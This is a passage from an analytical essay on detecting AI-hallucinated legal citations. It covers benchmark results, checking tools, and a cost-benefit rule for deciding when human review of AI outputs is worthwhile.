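Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested how well language models can do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before chatbots became common and put false citations into half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what cases had decided. The models could search CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, and the web. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but the rate varied by type:

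| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | A database of citations | Over 80% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | A database of citations | Over 80% |
| Quotation has altered words | The text of the opinion | 95.2% |
| Case doesn't support the claim | The text and an understanding of it | 83.2% |
| Page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 52.8% |

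False alarms were a bigger problem. Only 40.8% of GPT-5's warnings were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, running Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its warnings but caught only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full set were false, far more than in most briefs. If the models performed the same way on a brief with 100 citations and two errors, GPT-5 would raise roughly 39 false alarms and Claude Code about six. Newer models should do better, but someone would still have to investigate the warnings.

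Some false alarms happen because free databases are incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 65.9%. Many free copies of opinions also lack official page numbers, so a better model alone would not fix every mistake.

Having the cited text doesn't guarantee a good check either. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page or case and asked whether it supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it discussed the right topic. When told to check the page more strictly, they caught more errors but also raised more false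 alarms.

Several checking tools became available to lawyers in 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free ones from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) presents another. The legal software company Filevine sells a brief checker and a tool that tracks how later courts have treated a case, and its chief executive says they match or beat the leading products (Ambrogi, 2026, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*). ACL and ICLR already use software to flag suspect references in research papers, then have people check the flagged references before rejecting a paper.

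Courts could do the same when they receive a filing. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest automatic screening so that law clerks can spend less time chasing invented cases and more time helping people without lawyers. They note that Los Angeles County has worked with Stanford on AI tools that look for defects in requests for default judgments.

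### What still needs a person

A rule can make a person responsible for AI output without requiring that person to check every output by hand. Florida's Rule 2.515, for example, holds signers responsible for the result but lets them decide how to check it, so a lawyer could use software for part of the work. A common objection to automatic checking is that someone must answer for mistakes. That is a good reason to name a responsible person, since a court can fine or suspend a lawyer but can't punish a program.

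People also need someone to appeal to. A patient who finds a false diagnosis in their record, or a claimant whose benefits a system has stopped, needs a person with the power to recheck the facts and change the outcome. An organisation can provide this appeal without reviewing every output in advance, as long as people know about the decision and any AI summary that influenced it, and can challenge the decision before it does lasting harm.

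Software may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Three AI reviewers together raised 3.1 distinct issues per paper, while three human reviewers raised 11.5, partly because the AI reviewers repeated each other's points much more. Using models from different companies may not prevent this, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge about the AI agents that audited their analysis. A database lookup avoids much of this problem because it compares the draft with a record that no language model wrote.

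Some errors depend on facts that only the professional knows. If an AI scribe writes "start aspirin" and the doctor had decided against it without saying so aloud, neither the transcript nor a second model can reveal the mistake, but the doctor can correct it in seconds.

### Sorting tasks by what checking is worth

An organisation can decide which outputs need human review by comparing the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. Let *L* be the loss that one error causes to everyone affected, including clients and patients. With *e*, *d* and *k* again standing for the error rate, the detection rate and the cost of a check, review is worthwhile when

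e × d × L > k.

Any damage that reviewers do to sound outputs counts as part of *k*. Unlike the earlier condition for a self-interested reviewer, this one doesn't depend on whether anyone would trace the error to them. The figures below are illustrative and value staff time at $3 a minute:

| | Case cited in a brief | Drug dose in a visit note | Summary of a routine meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 5% |
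| Loss from one error | $5,000 | $50,000 | $20 |
| Share of errors a reviewer finds | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Average loss one check prevents | $80 | $250 | $0.80 |
| Cost of one check | $30 | $3 | $30 |
| What software can check | Existence, quotations and some claims | Implausible doses | Agreement with a recording, if one exists |

For the brief, the firm should run the software first and then have someone read the cited passages. If the software removes half of the errors, reading a passage costs $30 and still prevents an average loss of $40. If it removed three quarters, reading would prevent an average loss of only $20, and the firm could reasonably limit human checks to the citations that matter most to the argument.

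The doctor should check every dose, because the check takes little time, an error could be very serious and software has no access to what the doctor decided. The meeting summary doesn't need a routine check, and an occasional spot audit would be enough to find out whether the error rate is really about 5%.

Relins and Birks object that organisations can't sort tasks this neatly, because the stakes depend on how people later use an output. A summary of a police incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. Many small uses can also influence an organisation's decisions without any one of them seeming important. A rule can address the first problem by requiring a new check whenever someone uses an output for a more serious purpose. The supervisor would then have to read the original incident report before deciding, even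 though nobody had to check the summary when the AI wrote it.
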